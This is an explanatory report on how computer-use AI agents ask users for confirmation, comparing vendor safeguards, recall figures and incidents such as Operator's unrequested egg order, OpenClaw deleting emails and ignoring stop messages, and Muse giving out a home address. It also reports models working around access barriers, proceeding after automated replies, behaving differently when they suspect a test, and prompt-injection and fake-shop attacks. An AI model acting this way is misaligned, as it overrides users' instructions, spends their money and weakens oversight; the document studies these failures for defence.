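Not every account has all four levels, and the standard account-wide menu leaves out the last one. A user can set different levels for two accounts in the same app, such as a stricter one for a work mailbox than for a personal one. OpenAI decides what counts as low-risk, so a user can't specify that invitations to family members are low-risk but invitations to clients aren't.

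On the desktop, OpenAI lets users choose whether Codex asks for approval, uses automatic review or has full access. In the first mode, Codex can edit files in the current workspace and run routine commands, but it asks before using the internet or going outside the workspace. Because this rule depends on where the agent acts rather than how much harm it does, Codex might overwrite the only copy of a report in the workspace without asking, but ask before downloading a harmless font.

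Users can also type a confirmation rule into their request, as Atlas users could with approval checkpoints. One sentence is enough, such as "Ask me before you change anything in my calendar." But the rule works only if the model follows it, and the user may have to repeat it for the next task.

Employers have more control than individual users. According to OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace*, administrators can allow or block particular sites, applications, uploads and downloads. Members can't relax these rules or override them with their own approval. Administrators also choose whether an ordinary site approval lasts for a single turn or the whole conversation.

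### A separate model that checks

A checking model can catch an action that the acting model should have asked about, but it can also interrupt a harmless task. Operator had a monitor that checked the screen for prompt injections. Willison reproduces a screenshot from Miles Brundage in which the user had asked for a meme with the caption "I can assist with any user request". The monitor flagged the caption as a possible attack, and Operator stopped until the user clicked "Mark safe and resume". The caption contained words that often appear in attacks, and the monitor didn't account for the user having supplied them.

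Automatic review checks the proposed action instead of the screen. With either kind of checker, an attacker has to fool two models, but both may make the same mistake, particularly if they come from the same company and process the same page.

### Google's confirmation signal

Google builds a check into the service that developers use to run its Gemini models as computer-use agents. The Decoder's *New Google model to autonomously control browsers and mobile apps* reported that in an early version for Gemini 2.5, a safety service reviewed every proposed action before it ran.

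In the current version, the developer's program sends Google the user's request and a screenshot. Google returns a proposed action, such as a click at a particular point, with a short statement of the model's intent. An internal safety system can attach a decision that the action is allowed, blocked or in need of confirmation. If the decision is "require_confirmation", the program should show the user the explanation and wait. Once the user agrees, the program performs the action and sends back the result with "safety_acknowledgement" set to true.

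Google's safety system applies seven categories:

- Payments, checkouts and regulated goods
- Changes to health, financial or government records
- Emails, chat messages and drafts
- New accounts
- Changes to files, sharing and deletion
- Cookie banners and privacy prompts
- Terms of service and contracts

Developers can switch off some of these categories. In Google's example, an agent that archives old logs runs with the file category disabled. Google warns that the model may still return a confirmation request in some cases, so the program must always be able to handle one. The category for cookie banners requires the user to take over, which seems excessive given how many sites have them.

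The signal works only if the developer's program acts on it. That program carries out the action and fills in the acknowledgement, whether or not a person has seen the question. Google's sample function prints the explanation and then returns "CONTINUE" without waiting for an answer. It is obviously a placeholder, but an agent that used it unchanged would approve every warning on the user's behalf. The longer sample program earlier in the same guide executes each action without checking for a safety decision.

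Google also suggests that developers add their own written rules, and its sample shows how easily such rules become ambiguous. The model must "NEVER attempt to solve or bypass" a CAPTCHA, yet it must also ask the user to confirm before doing so. If the user says yes, the rules don't make clear whether the ban still applies. The sample also has the model fill in a form completely and ask for confirmation just before the final click. Rehberger's text box would defeat that rule, unless the model counted typing as a transfer of user data, which the sample lists separately.

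### Why instructions don't replace code

OpenAI tells developers to apply confirmation rules in the application and the environment where actions run. The program should determine whether to carry out a request, pause for approval or hand control to the user. OpenAI says instructions to the model complement these controls "but do not replace them".

A small desktop exercise in OpenAI's guide shows how a rule in code can guarantee limits on a model's actions. The model has to type a fixed note into an editor and save it. The program accepts only the note's text, "Select All" and "Save" as input, so it would block an attempt to open a mailbox even if a hostile instruction led the model to try.

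Few real tasks are that narrow. An agent that shops on the open web needs to click on pages its developer has never seen, and the harness may receive little information about each click. In an example from OpenAI, the model requests a left click at coordinates 405, 157, which selects a search field. On another page, the same request could place an order. The harness can look up what lies under the pointer, but a button labelled "Continue" might open a delivery page or charge the user's card. Google's statement of intent gives the harness a description to check, but the same model whose judgement is in question writes that description.

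Developers can make actions easier to recognise by giving the model named functions. If the only way to pay is a function called "pay" that takes an amount and a recipient, the program can check both and ask the user before running the function. This works well for a company's own shop or accounting system, but it doesn't help with an unfamiliar website, where the agent still has to use a mouse.

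Removing a capability also works only if no remaining action can have the same effect. Google lets developers exclude actions such as clicking and add a function that returns control to the user. In its mobile example, the agent can't click, so it should have to return control at the "Submit" button. But it can still type, and Google's typing action can optionally press Enter afterwards, which submits many forms.

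When an action is blocked, models sometimes try another route. OpenAI tested its models in work settings where they had just hit a barrier, such as an "access denied" error. Sol tried to get around the restriction in 64% of runs, and Astra in 19%. The barriers were mostly low-stakes and OpenAI had turned off its other safeguards, so these aren't rates for ordinary use. Still, the results are a good reason to protect the account or file itself instead of blocking a single button that leads to it.

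Site rules are simple to enforce but coarse. OpenAI has administrators identify websites by origin (roughly, the domain) rather than by page, so a rule can't let the agent compare prices at a shop without also giving it access to the checkout. An administrator can also bypass the company's baseline policy by mistake, because setting one group's policy to stop further matching makes the system skip every policy below it.

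### When one script performs many actions

OpenAI recommends having GPT-6 Astra write scripts instead of returning individual clicks. A script can contain loops and conditions, so the model might write a few lines that open every email from a shop, check its date and delete it if it is old. This saves a round trip to the model for each email.

When an agent acts through separate clicks, the harness can stop it before the first deletion. If the agent writes a script instead, the harness receives a single request to run code, which might delete 200 emails or place an order and send the receipt before anyone sees another screenshot. If the only safeguard is an instruction to ask first, one lapse by the model can cause all of this damage.

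OpenAI's sample program prints each script and runs it only if someone types "yes". OpenAI calls this a conservative demonstration. The check is safe in principle, but most users can't read code, and those who can will soon tire of reviewing every script.

OpenAI recommends that real products enforce permissions in the runtime and in the helper functions that scripts call. For example, a "delete" helper could count the selected emails and pause for approval before deleting any. The approval then covers the actual deletion, however the model wrote the loop in its script.

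The helper can't enforce confirmation if a script can bypass it. OpenAI's browser example gives scripts direct access to the page through Playwright, a library for controlling browsers, so a script could click "Delete" without calling the helper. To enforce the check, a developer has to withhold that access or make sure the signed-in account can't delete anything without a separate approval.

OpenAI also warns that two common ways of confining a script, Node.js's "vm" module and restricted Python variables, aren't security boundaries. It recommends running scripts in a disposable container or virtual machine with as few privileges as possible, kept apart from the program that holds the credentials. In OpenAI's sample, the program stops waiting for a script after 30 seconds, but the script may still be running, so an order could go through after the user has seen an error.

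### Dividing the work between judgement and code

Trained judgement is most useful where a developer couldn't have written the rule in advance. For example, a model can recognize that a "Claim my trial" button starts a subscription, while code would need a rule for each such button. But the same model may ask for confirmation in one run and not in the next, and a developer can't show in advance that it will ask every time.

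A stop enforced in code applies the same way every time, even when it makes no sense. A ban on uploads blocks a holiday photo as well as a stolen tax return. In Rehberger's attack, a list of permitted sites would have kept Operator off his page however persuasive the GitHub issue was. A coded search for the user's email address in outgoing text might also have worked, but only if the program had the address and the agent hadn't been told to disguise it, for example by spelling it backwards.

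For a shopping agent, it makes sense for code to control which sites are permitted and any access to stored cards, because code can check these without interpreting a page. The written policy can cover messages, unfamiliar buttons and anything else that depends on meaning. A checking model is worth adding for actions that code can't identify and where a mistake would be serious.

A developer can test the part of the confirmation rule that is enforced in code without running the model. OpenAI provides a booking demo with a rehearsal mode, in which scripted choices replace the model's. A developer can use the same method to simulate a model that never asks for confirmation, by sending the harness an order, a deletion and an upload to an unknown site. If any of these actions goes through, the user depends on the model's judgement for that action.

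## Measuring whether the agent asks when it should

A developer can check a hard-coded stop by sending it a scripted order, but has to run the model on many tasks to measure how often it asks on its own judgement. If 200 test cases need a confirmation and the agent asks in 184 of them, its confirmation recall is 92%.

The counterpart is the rate of unnecessary confirmations, which depends heavily on the denominator. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps to buy a pair of shoes, and only placing the order requires confirmation. The agent asks before placing the order and, on average, before 2% of the other 49 steps. Even this 2% error rate produces about one needless question per purchase, so about half of the questions the user answers are needless. Researchers often report precision, the share of questions that were necessary, which here would be about 50%.

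### OpenAI's recall figures

OpenAI tested Operator on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action before its release in January 2025, and found an average recall of 92%. According to OpenAI, the o3-based model that replaced the original in May scored 94% on the same test and asked before every financial transaction. ChatGPT agent scored 91.0% in July. OpenAI also tested ChatGPT agent on actions the company considered critical, and found a recall of 100% for financial transactions and permission changes, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages.

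OpenAI introduced a new version of the test with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. It reported results under the same headings in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

| Model | Test | Overall or general recall | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator on GPT-4o | 2025 | 92% | Not given | Not given |
| Operator on o3 | 2025 | 94% | 100% | Not given |
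| ChatGPT agent | 2025 | 91.0% | 100% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2026 | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2026 | 91% | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 94% | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | 93% | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2026 | 94% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2026 | 93% | 100% | 99% |

ChatGPT agent scored 91% and GPT-5.4 scored 94%, but the scores come from different tests, so the increase doesn't show that agents got better at asking. OpenAI calls the newer test an improved version but doesn't explain how its cases differ. The conditions also changed, because OpenAI moved from a trained policy to a written one.

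Small differences in score mean little, even within the 2025 test. OpenAI first reported scores of 92% and 94% for the two Operator models, then listed them at 90.8% and 92.1% when it published ChatGPT agent's score. If each of the 607 tasks is one independent case, a score of 92% has a margin of error of about two points either way.

An average can also hide a serious gap. If OpenAI gave all 20 categories equal weight, an agent that never asked in one of them could still average 92% by asking in about 97% of cases in the others. Each category also has only about 30 tasks. If an agent asked in all 30, a developer could be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than about one case in ten. To show with the same confidence that it misses fewer than one order in 1,000, the developer would need about 3,000 test orders without a miss.

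OpenAI says that its recall figure for ChatGPT agent is an underestimate and that a large fraction of the recorded failures are false negatives, presumably cases in which the agent asked but the test didn't register it. If half the failures were false negatives, actual recall would be about 95.5%. Such errors might also explain why general recall has stayed between 91% and 94% across all seven models in the newer test. Alternatively, the policy may be unclear in the remaining cases, so that a better model wouldn't score much higher.

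For financial transactions, Sol and Terra scored slightly worse than GPT-5.5. At 98% recall, an agent places one order in 50 without asking. OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases behind these scores, so the drop could be due to chance, but the figures don't show that newer models ask more reliably before spending money.

The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, worries that high scores on the actions OpenAI cares about most may not carry over to risks that nobody thought to test. This seems right, especially for buttons and services unlike those used to place an order or send an email.

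### Five actions in one task

A recall of 92% is less reassuring when a task contains several consequential actions. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a hotel, email the details to a friend, share a calendar, cancel an older reservation and delete some files. All five actions need a question. If the agent's misses are independent, the chance that it asks about all five is:

0.92 × 0.92 × 0.92 × 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.66

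So in about a third of such tasks, the agent takes at least one of the five actions without asking. With 94% recall, it would ask about all five in 73% of them.

Misses probably aren't independent, because an agent that overlooks one kind of action is likely to overlook it again. If recall is 92% for each action, the chance that the agent misses no questions in a task is between 60% and 92%, depending on how the misses are distributed. It is 60% if the agent never misses more than one question in a task, and 92% if it asks either every question it should in a task or none of them. The average number of missed questions is 0.4 per task in both cases.

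OpenAI found that a related kind of error builds up over long sessions with dots, its always-on agents. In each run, a dot completed an initial task, five or ten related tasks and a final task. What the dot was allowed to do often changed between tasks without the user saying so. OpenAI flagged violations in 8.6% of runs with five middle tasks and 19.7% of runs with ten. If every task had carried the same risk, the rate for the longer runs would have been only about 14%. The violations were moderate, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks, and OpenAI saw no severe ones.

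When the agent does ask, the user still has to notice the error. If the agent is as likely to ask about a mistaken action as about a correct one, a simple formula gives the share of mistakes that the user stops:

recall × share of mistakes the user notices when asked

In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people rejected 45% of unsafe requests when the prompt gave only a short description, and 76% with the most informative prompt. If an agent's recall were 92%, people would stop 41% of its mistakes with the short description and 70% with the most informative prompt. Raising recall to 100% with the short description would only increase the share stopped from 41% to 45%. A developer whose agent already has a recall of 92% would therefore prevent far more mistakes by making the prompt more informative than by raising recall further.

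Hossain and colleagues made their unsafe requests look harmless, so people would presumably notice a wrong shoe size more often. But one reading of OpenAI's estimate for Operator is that confirmations stop 90% of mistakes. With a recall of 92%, users would have to catch about 98% of the mistakes they were asked about to reach that figure.

The formula probably overestimates the agent's performance, because one misunderstanding can cause both the mistake and the failure to ask. An agent that thinks "Reserve" is a link to the available dates will make the reservation and see no reason to ask.

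### Refusing high-stakes financial tasks

For tasks that an agent must refuse, the equivalent measure is the share it refuses. OpenAI reported 94% for Operator on a synthetic set of high-risk tasks, including banking transactions and high-stakes decisions. In July 2025, OpenAI gave separate figures for high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers. The original Operator model refused 92% of them, the o3 version 98%, and ChatGPT agent 89%.

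ChatGPT agent therefore failed to refuse about one in nine of these requests, compared with one in 50 for the model it replaced. OpenAI doesn't explain the decline. The new agent did better on other prohibited tasks, refusing 97.0% of disallowed financial activities, such as gambling, and 98.5% of tasks that would invade someone's privacy.

OpenAI doesn't report what happened after the missed refusals. ChatGPT agent may still have asked before completing the transfers, since it asked before every financial transaction in the test of critical actions. Asking would help if a hostile page had caused the transfer, but not much if the user had requested it.

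OpenAI's early refusal tables measured needless refusals as well as missed ones, while its confirmation tables measured only missed confirmations. On a standard set of chat requests, Operator avoided needless refusals in 55% of cases, compared with 90% for GPT-4o. In OpenAI's separate test of agent tasks, the o3 version cut needless refusals from 30% to 13%. It also refused all the illicit and prohibited financial tasks, up from 97% for the original version. A better model can therefore reduce both errors at once, and there is no obvious reason why this shouldn't also be possible for confirmations.

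### Counting needless questions

OpenAI tracks unnecessary confirmations, but mainly as a way models avoid work. A model that replies "Would you like me to go ahead?" to a clear request appears careful but hasn't done the task. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 report lists "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" among deceptive behaviours, alongside false claims about completed work. OpenAI had earlier found this behaviour in GPT-5.1.

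To estimate how often this happens, OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details and has the new model write its own version of the last reply. An automated grader then labels the replies. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that this method predicted actual rates of misbehaviour substantially better than the alternatives when those rates had changed by at least a factor of 1.5. But most of these conversations presumably don't involve operating a browser, so the results are weak evidence of how often a shopping agent asks needlessly.

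OpenAI added a test called "Confirmation Consent" with GPT-5.6. It covers cases in which the agent asks for permission even though the task is clear and no policy requires it to ask. However, the published score measures whether a second model can detect this behaviour from the agent's written reasoning, not how often the behaviour occurs.

OpenAI's test of automatic review in dots is a better model for a confirmation test. OpenAI took records of its employees' dots at work and edited them so that one action was no longer allowed, for example by deleting the sentence in which the user had permitted it. It made 30 cases for each of six kinds of problem and measured how many the reviewer blocked. It also ran the reviewer on 5,000 unedited requests to see how many ordinary actions it would deny. The reviewer did worst when it was unclear whether the user had authorised the action.

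Outside OpenAI, *iPrefBench* (2026) measures both errors for agents that operate a phone. Its questions concern missing details, such as a preference the agent can't infer from the user's history, rather than permission to act. The best agent asked for only 44.3% of the details it could get no other way. Between 60% and 77% of the agents' questions were necessary. Adding a separate phase for clarifying the request led the agents to ask more of the necessary questions and complete more tasks, but a larger share of their questions were unnecessary. *iPrefBench* also mentions AppWorld-UL, a test that includes situations where an agent should seek confirmation.

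There is no single correct balance between needless questions and missed ones. In early interviews by Zhou and colleagues, seven of eight participants disliked an agent that let them check its work only at the end, but one said they would rather do the task themselves than check every step. A needless question takes the user a few seconds, whereas a missed one can make them lose a mailbox or a month's rent. A developer should therefore accept many more needless questions before a bank payment than before a calendar change.

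### Independent tests of risky actions

An agent can't ask about a risky action that it doesn't recognise. Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *WebGuard*, tested this ability on 4,939 actions from 193 real websites. Trained annotators explored each site for up to an hour and gave every action one of three labels:

- Safe: no lasting effect, such as following a link or typing a review without submitting it
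- Low risk: a minor, reversible effect on the user alone, such as adding an item to a cart
- High risk: a serious or irreversible effect, or one that may affect others, such as sending an email or scheduling a test drive

The researchers then showed models a page and a proposed action and asked them for the action's label. OpenAI's o3 recognised between 26% and 51% of high-risk actions, depending on the group of websites and whether it received a screenshot or the page's text. The reasoning models were more accurate overall than comparable models but tended to underestimate high risks.

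GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, did better on this measure. In one of the two formats, it recognised between 64% and 80% of high-risk actions but labelled only 7% to 22% of low-risk actions correctly. It probably marked many low-risk actions as high-risk. If so, an agent that relied on it would ask for confirmation even before low-risk actions such as adding shoes to a cart.

Training on examples raised the share of high-risk actions that a small open model recognised from 20% to 76%. The trained model recognised only 67% on social and entertainment sites, two kinds that its training didn't include. The trained models also wrongly flagged buttons labelled "Checkout", which often just open the next page, and intermediate steps in a passport application.

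These results are more than a year old, and current models would probably do much better. The scores also aren't comparable with OpenAI's recall figures, because the models judged single actions without carrying out a task. But Zheng and colleagues' standard is still useful. They consider even 95% recall intolerable for payments and legal commitments, since the check would miss one risky action in 20. By that standard, OpenAI's general recall of 93% or 94% is too low for such actions, and its scores of 98% to 100% for transactions are much closer to what a user needs.

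A more recent experiment shows that an agent may recognise that an action is harmful and still take it. *SEAM* (2026) recreated the exact moment at which an agent was about to submit a form. It let one copy of the agent continue, and asked another copy first whether to submit or stop. Asking first reduced harmful submissions by 5 to 12 percentage points and lowered performance on harmless tasks by less than 3 points.

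The effect depended on where the warning sign was. When it was on the page in front of the agent, the agent chose to stop in 29% to 45% of harmful tasks, and harmful submissions fell by 17 to 27 points. When the agent had read the warning sign in an email several steps earlier, it chose to stop in only 2% to 14% of them, and the question made almost no difference. This suggests that a self-check just before an order should repeat the user's restrictions and the relevant earlier facts, as a good question to the user does. The harness also has to enforce the answer, because in one set of runs the agent submitted the form anyway in 14 of the 66 cases in which it had answered "stop".

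An agent may also ask for permission and then act without waiting for an answer. OpenAI published results from tests in which the UK government's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation. Astra often asked the user for permission to take certain actions (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some cases, its reasoning showed that it had identified the messages as automated. A recall test that checks only whether the agent asked would count these cases as successes.

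### What happens without confirmations

On OpenAI's computer-use safety benchmark, the test mentioned earlier that tries to provoke misbehaviour, GPT-5.6 Sol had a failure rate of 22.0% and Astra 2.4%, with neither the confirmation policy nor automatic review in place. Three Claude models had failure rates between 9.5% and 18.3%, but they were tested in a simple research setup that may not reflect the safeguards in Anthropic's own products.

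Astra's low score is good evidence that the model itself has become more careful. That makes it reasonable to drop questions about minor, reversible steps, but it doesn't show that developers can safely drop all questions. The benchmark combines all kinds of failure into one rate, so a misplaced file might count as much as a payment to a stranger. OpenAI also notes that Codex users never get the version without confirmations.

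In the separate workplace test described earlier, the written policy greatly reduced unauthorised transactions by OpenAI's cheaper models. According to OpenAI, the rate fell from 33.5% to 5.3% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 24.6% to 4.6% for Terra. Both rates are close to Astra's 4.3% with the same policy. A company that runs Luna or Terra to save money therefore has a stronger reason to keep the confirmation questions than one that runs Astra.

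For destructive actions, such as deleting data, Astra had a failure rate of 0.0% with and without the policy. The test therefore gives no evidence that asking before a deletion makes Astra safer. But a single wrong deletion can do so much harm that a clean result in one test isn't enough reason to stop asking.

The workplace test also gives a reason not to rely on recall alone. Sol asked before 98% of financial transactions in the recall test, but it made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 7.4% in the workplace test, even with the policy. The rates measure different things, but the gap is most likely due to the ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions in the workplace tasks. An agent that reliably asks before an obvious purchase may not ask when it wrongly believes the user has already agreed.

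Astra may also behave better in tests than in use. When OpenAI replayed past Codex tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left those tasks out, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so suspicion of a test doesn't explain the whole improvement.

### Figures that developers don't publish

OpenAI is the only major developer that appears to publish confirmation recall, which measures how often an agent asks when it should. Anthropic, Google, Perplexity and Microsoft don't seem to publish it. Anthropic gives the success rate of prompt injections against Claude in Chrome, and Google documents the categories that trigger its confirmation signal. OpenAI left the recall table out of the model safety section of its GPT-6 Astra report, although it had included one in that section for GPT-5.6.

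OpenAI also hasn't published general recall broken down by action, so someone who wants an agent to clean up a mailbox can't look up how often it asks before deleting. It hasn't published the rate of needless questions in the same browser tasks either, so a developer can't tell whether a new model has become better at judging which actions matter or just asks more often.

No company appears to report how often users decline its agent's confirmation requests, although companies could count this from their logs. A low rate could mean either that the agent rarely makes mistakes or that users approve without reading. A developer could tell these apart by inserting a few deliberately wrong requests into volunteers' sessions and counting how many they approve.

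## Cases in which the agent acted without asking

Since 2025, users and outside testers have described agents that bought something, deleted emails or gave out a home address without the user's clear approval. Four of these cases are documented well enough to examine closely. The agents failed to ask for different reasons, and a fix for one failure would often not have prevented the others.

### Eggs that nobody ordered

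In February 2025, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave it his address. In his account, which the NZ Herald republished, Operator needed his log-ins for grocery delivery services. Fowler didn't consider at the time that the log-ins also gave it access to his saved credit cards.

Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site called Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler told Operator it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it moved on to Instacart. He walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase.

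Operator bought a dozen eggs for $13.19, more than twice Mercato's price. Delivery, a tip and other charges brought the total to $31.43, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*. In its announcement of Operator, quoted by Futurism, OpenAI had said that the agent needed the user's approval before submitting an order.

OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The company was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations" and had begun tightening the confirmation requirements. It also wanted Operator to better detect ambiguous situations in which it should ask the user.

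OpenAI didn't explain what went wrong. Operator may have misunderstood the task, since Fowler had mentioned delivery, given an address and allowed it to add eggs to a cart. But a misunderstanding can't fully explain the error, because Operator was supposed to ask for confirmation even when the user had requested a purchase. It also declined an Instacart membership, so it could recognise at least one commitment that Fowler didn't want. It probably treated placing the order as another step in finding a price.

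Operator's confirmation rule was in its training and its system prompt, so once the model failed to ask, there was probably nothing else to stop the order. Watch mode evidently didn't cover Instacart, because Operator kept working after Fowler had left. Fowler wrote that Operator "actively broke out of safety guardrails", and the AI Incident Database similarly describes it as bypassing a safeguard, but both descriptions make the safeguard sound stronger than it was.

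When an agent doesn't recognise an action as consequential, the remedy is a check that doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. The card company knew about the purchase within minutes. If it had asked Fowler to approve the charge instead of notifying him afterwards, he could have stopped Operator's order. A spending cap alone would have helped only if he had set it below $31. He could also have used a grocery account with no saved card, a sensible precaution for any task that only involves comparing prices.

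### An instruction lost in a long session

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", according to her posts reproduced in Willison (2026). The agent, which ran on her Mac mini and took instructions through a messaging app, deleted more than 200 emails from her main inbox, TechBriefly (2026) reported.

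Yue blamed compaction. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and a long session eventually reaches that limit. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains that the system then compresses the earlier material so that the agent can continue. Yue's main inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and her instruction was lost as a result.

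OpenClaw had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. Longer testing there would probably not have revealed the problem, because the agent never had to compress anything.

Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., Yue sent OpenClaw four messages, starting with a question about what it was doing and ending with "STOP OPENCLAW". It kept running commands, one of which included a comment about looping until everything old was gone. Yue had to run to the computer and shut down the agent's processes. Compaction doesn't fully explain why OpenClaw kept going, because her messages were new and weren't part of the text that the system had already compressed. Perhaps the harness didn't pass them to the model until it had finished its current work.

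Afterwards, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, the agent admitted that it had violated her instruction and promised that it wouldn't happen again. Models readily accept blame when a user accuses them, so the admission doesn't help to establish the cause. The promise was only text in the conversation, so the next compaction could remove it.

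Nobody seems to have published an explanation from OpenClaw's developer, so the diagnosis is Yue's own. The harm is also a little unclear because one of the agent's commands referred to putting emails in the trash, and if they went there, she may have been able to restore them.

A developer can reduce this risk by storing the user's restrictions outside the conversation and adding them back, word for word, after every compaction, although the model could still fail to follow them. A stronger remedy here would have been for the harness to allow searches and hold every other Gmail command until Yue approved it. This was possible because OpenClaw reached Gmail through typed commands, and searching was a separate command. Yue had asked only for suggestions, so the agent didn't need the ability to delete anything yet.

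A request to stop should also go to the harness, which can end the session even if the model doesn't stop. The first emails would still have been lost, but Yue could have used her phone to save the rest.

### A purchase from a fake shop

The security company Guardio tested how Perplexity's browser, Comet, handled old-fashioned scams. Researchers built a fake Walmart shop, opened it in Comet and told the browser, "Buy me an Apple Watch." Guardio described the test in *Scamlexity*, which Windows Central's *A perfect trust chain gone rogue* dates to 20 August 2025.

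Guardio built a fake online shop and tested several times whether Perplexity's Comet browser would buy a watch from it. In some runs, Comet treated the shop as suspicious and refused, and in some it asked the user to complete the checkout. In others, it put the watch in the cart, filled in the saved address and credit card details, and placed the order without asking. On a real scam site, this would have given the card number to a fraudster. Perplexity doesn't seem to have replied publicly to Guardio's report.

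Unlike Fowler, the user in this test asked for a purchase, but the request didn't name a shop, a model or a price. Apple Watches differ in price by hundreds of dollars, so Comet should have asked before ordering, even if it had been on Walmart's own site. A developer who accepts pre-approval for orders could still argue that Comet already had permission.

A confirmation might have prevented the purchase, depending on what it showed. Comet apparently mistook the shop for Walmart in the runs where it bought the watch. If Comet had written the question itself, it might have asked, "Shall I buy this watch from Walmart?" The user in Guardio's scenario had reached the site through something like a misleading advertisement and presumably also believed it was Walmart, so they would probably have said yes.

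A better confirmation prompt would have shown the site's actual address and mentioned that the user had never bought anything there. The harness can get the address from the browser, so the address would be correct even if the page had fooled the agent. On hostile pages in general, a confirmation helps only when it shows the user the real action, including who will receive the money or data.

Guardio recommends building phishing detection and site reputation checks into the agent. Guardio works in scam protection, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the advice is sound. These checks won't catch everything, though. Google Safe Browsing, which warns people about dangerous websites, was active in Comet and didn't block the fake shop. A new shop has no bad reputation yet, so the agent should treat a lack of history as a reason to ask the user.

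### Mistakes the user can't see

An agent can also ask at the right moment and still lead the user into a mistake. Confirmed public incidents of this kind are hard to find, perhaps because people who approved an error blame themselves, or because a developer can point to the approval. Guardio's tests and Fowler's column do show how such mistakes can happen.

In another of Guardio's tests, Comet processed a fake bank email. The sender's address clearly didn't belong to the bank, but Comet treated the message as genuine, opened the link and prompted the user to sign in on a phishing page. Comet left the password to the user, as an agent is supposed to do in a takeover, but the user never saw the suspicious address, and the page had come from an assistant they trusted.

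When the user takes over from the agent, the system should therefore check the site before the user types anything. ChatGPT's secure sign-in form, which checks for phishing and previews the site's address, is a reasonable response to this problem. The check should run separately from the agent, because in Guardio's test the agent had already accepted the page as genuine.

Fowler found a subtler error when he asked Operator to find him a cheaper internet plan. Operator reported one for $13 a month, but it had overlooked a minus sign, and the plan actually cost $13 less than the $68 he was already paying. Fowler looked at the browser window only because the price seemed too low. When he asked for the full cost, Operator gave the right total and found that the price would rise by $16 after an introductory period, to about $3 more than he was already paying.

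Operator never tried to switch his plan. If it had asked, "Should I change you to the $13 plan?", it would have complied with its confirmation policy, and the question would have counted as a success in a recall test. But a less careful customer would have agreed to a bill about four times what they expected.

The egg order could have gone wrong in the same way even if Operator had asked first. Operator understated the total as $19.68, probably because Instacart's checkout page obscured some of the fees. Fowler would have declined at any price, since he hadn't asked for an order, but someone who did want the eggs might have approved $19.68 and been charged 60% more.

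Asking more often doesn't solve this problem, because the agent would repeat the same wrong number. Showing the relevant part of the page next to the agent's summary would help, and it would have exposed the minus sign. That wouldn't have been enough for the eggs, because the page itself was unclear. For purchases, the safest figure is the one the card network receives from the shop.

A record of what the user saw can also help resolve disputes after a purchase. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a Google payment protocol that creates records of the information presented to each participant for this purpose. Such a record could show whether the user had approved $19.68 or $31.43. A developer could also use these records to find out which of its agent's questions were misleading.

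### A stranger at the door

The most serious recent case, and the hardest to explain, involved Muse, a personal agent that runs on its own cloud computer. Meta launched it in September 2026. Later that month, the Toronto content creator Matt Robb let it handle the sale of a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace.

Sataua (2026) reports in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* that Robb said Muse had, within a day, agreed to a deal, given the buyer Robb's home address and arranged a pickup. He said that when the buyer arrived late at night, Muse sent "Yep, I'm here!" from his account, although he wasn't there and didn't know anyone was coming. Muse had also accepted a low offer, according to TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*.

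Robb and the buyer made amends, so the immediate harm was a wasted trip and an alarming evening. However, a stranger now has Robb's address, and Muse can't undo that.

Muse should have asked Robb before it shared the address and again before it agreed to a time. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported that Meta designed Muse to require approval for more sensitive actions and to proceed with lower-risk tasks that the user had already authorised. Meta's executives worried that people who have to approve every small action start approving reflexively. That is a good reason not to ask about every message to a buyer, but it doesn't justify sharing a home address without asking, since that question would come up perhaps once per sale.

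David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs replied on X that he had contacted Robb to investigate. He added that in similar reports Meta had investigated, Muse had consistently followed direct instructions and correctly asked for permission. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, points out that those earlier cases don't establish what happened to Robb. Muse may have overstepped its permissions, or Robb may have authorised more than he realised. Meta later talked to Robb about what went wrong, but it doesn't seem to have published its findings.

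Each of the causes behind the other failures could account for this one, and each would call for a different fix.

| Possible cause | What may have happened | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Muse didn't recognise the action as consequential | It treated the address as a routine answer to a buyer's question | Have the harness hold any message that contains the user's home address |
| An instruction got lost | Robb set a limit that Muse no longer had when the buyer wrote | Store the user's limits outside the conversation |
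| An outsider's text misled the agent | Muse treated the buyer's request for the address as permission to share it | Accept permission only from the user, through a channel that buyers can't write to |
| The user approved without seeing the problem | Robb gave a general permission that covered pickups | State in the request that Muse may share the address and invite people to the home |

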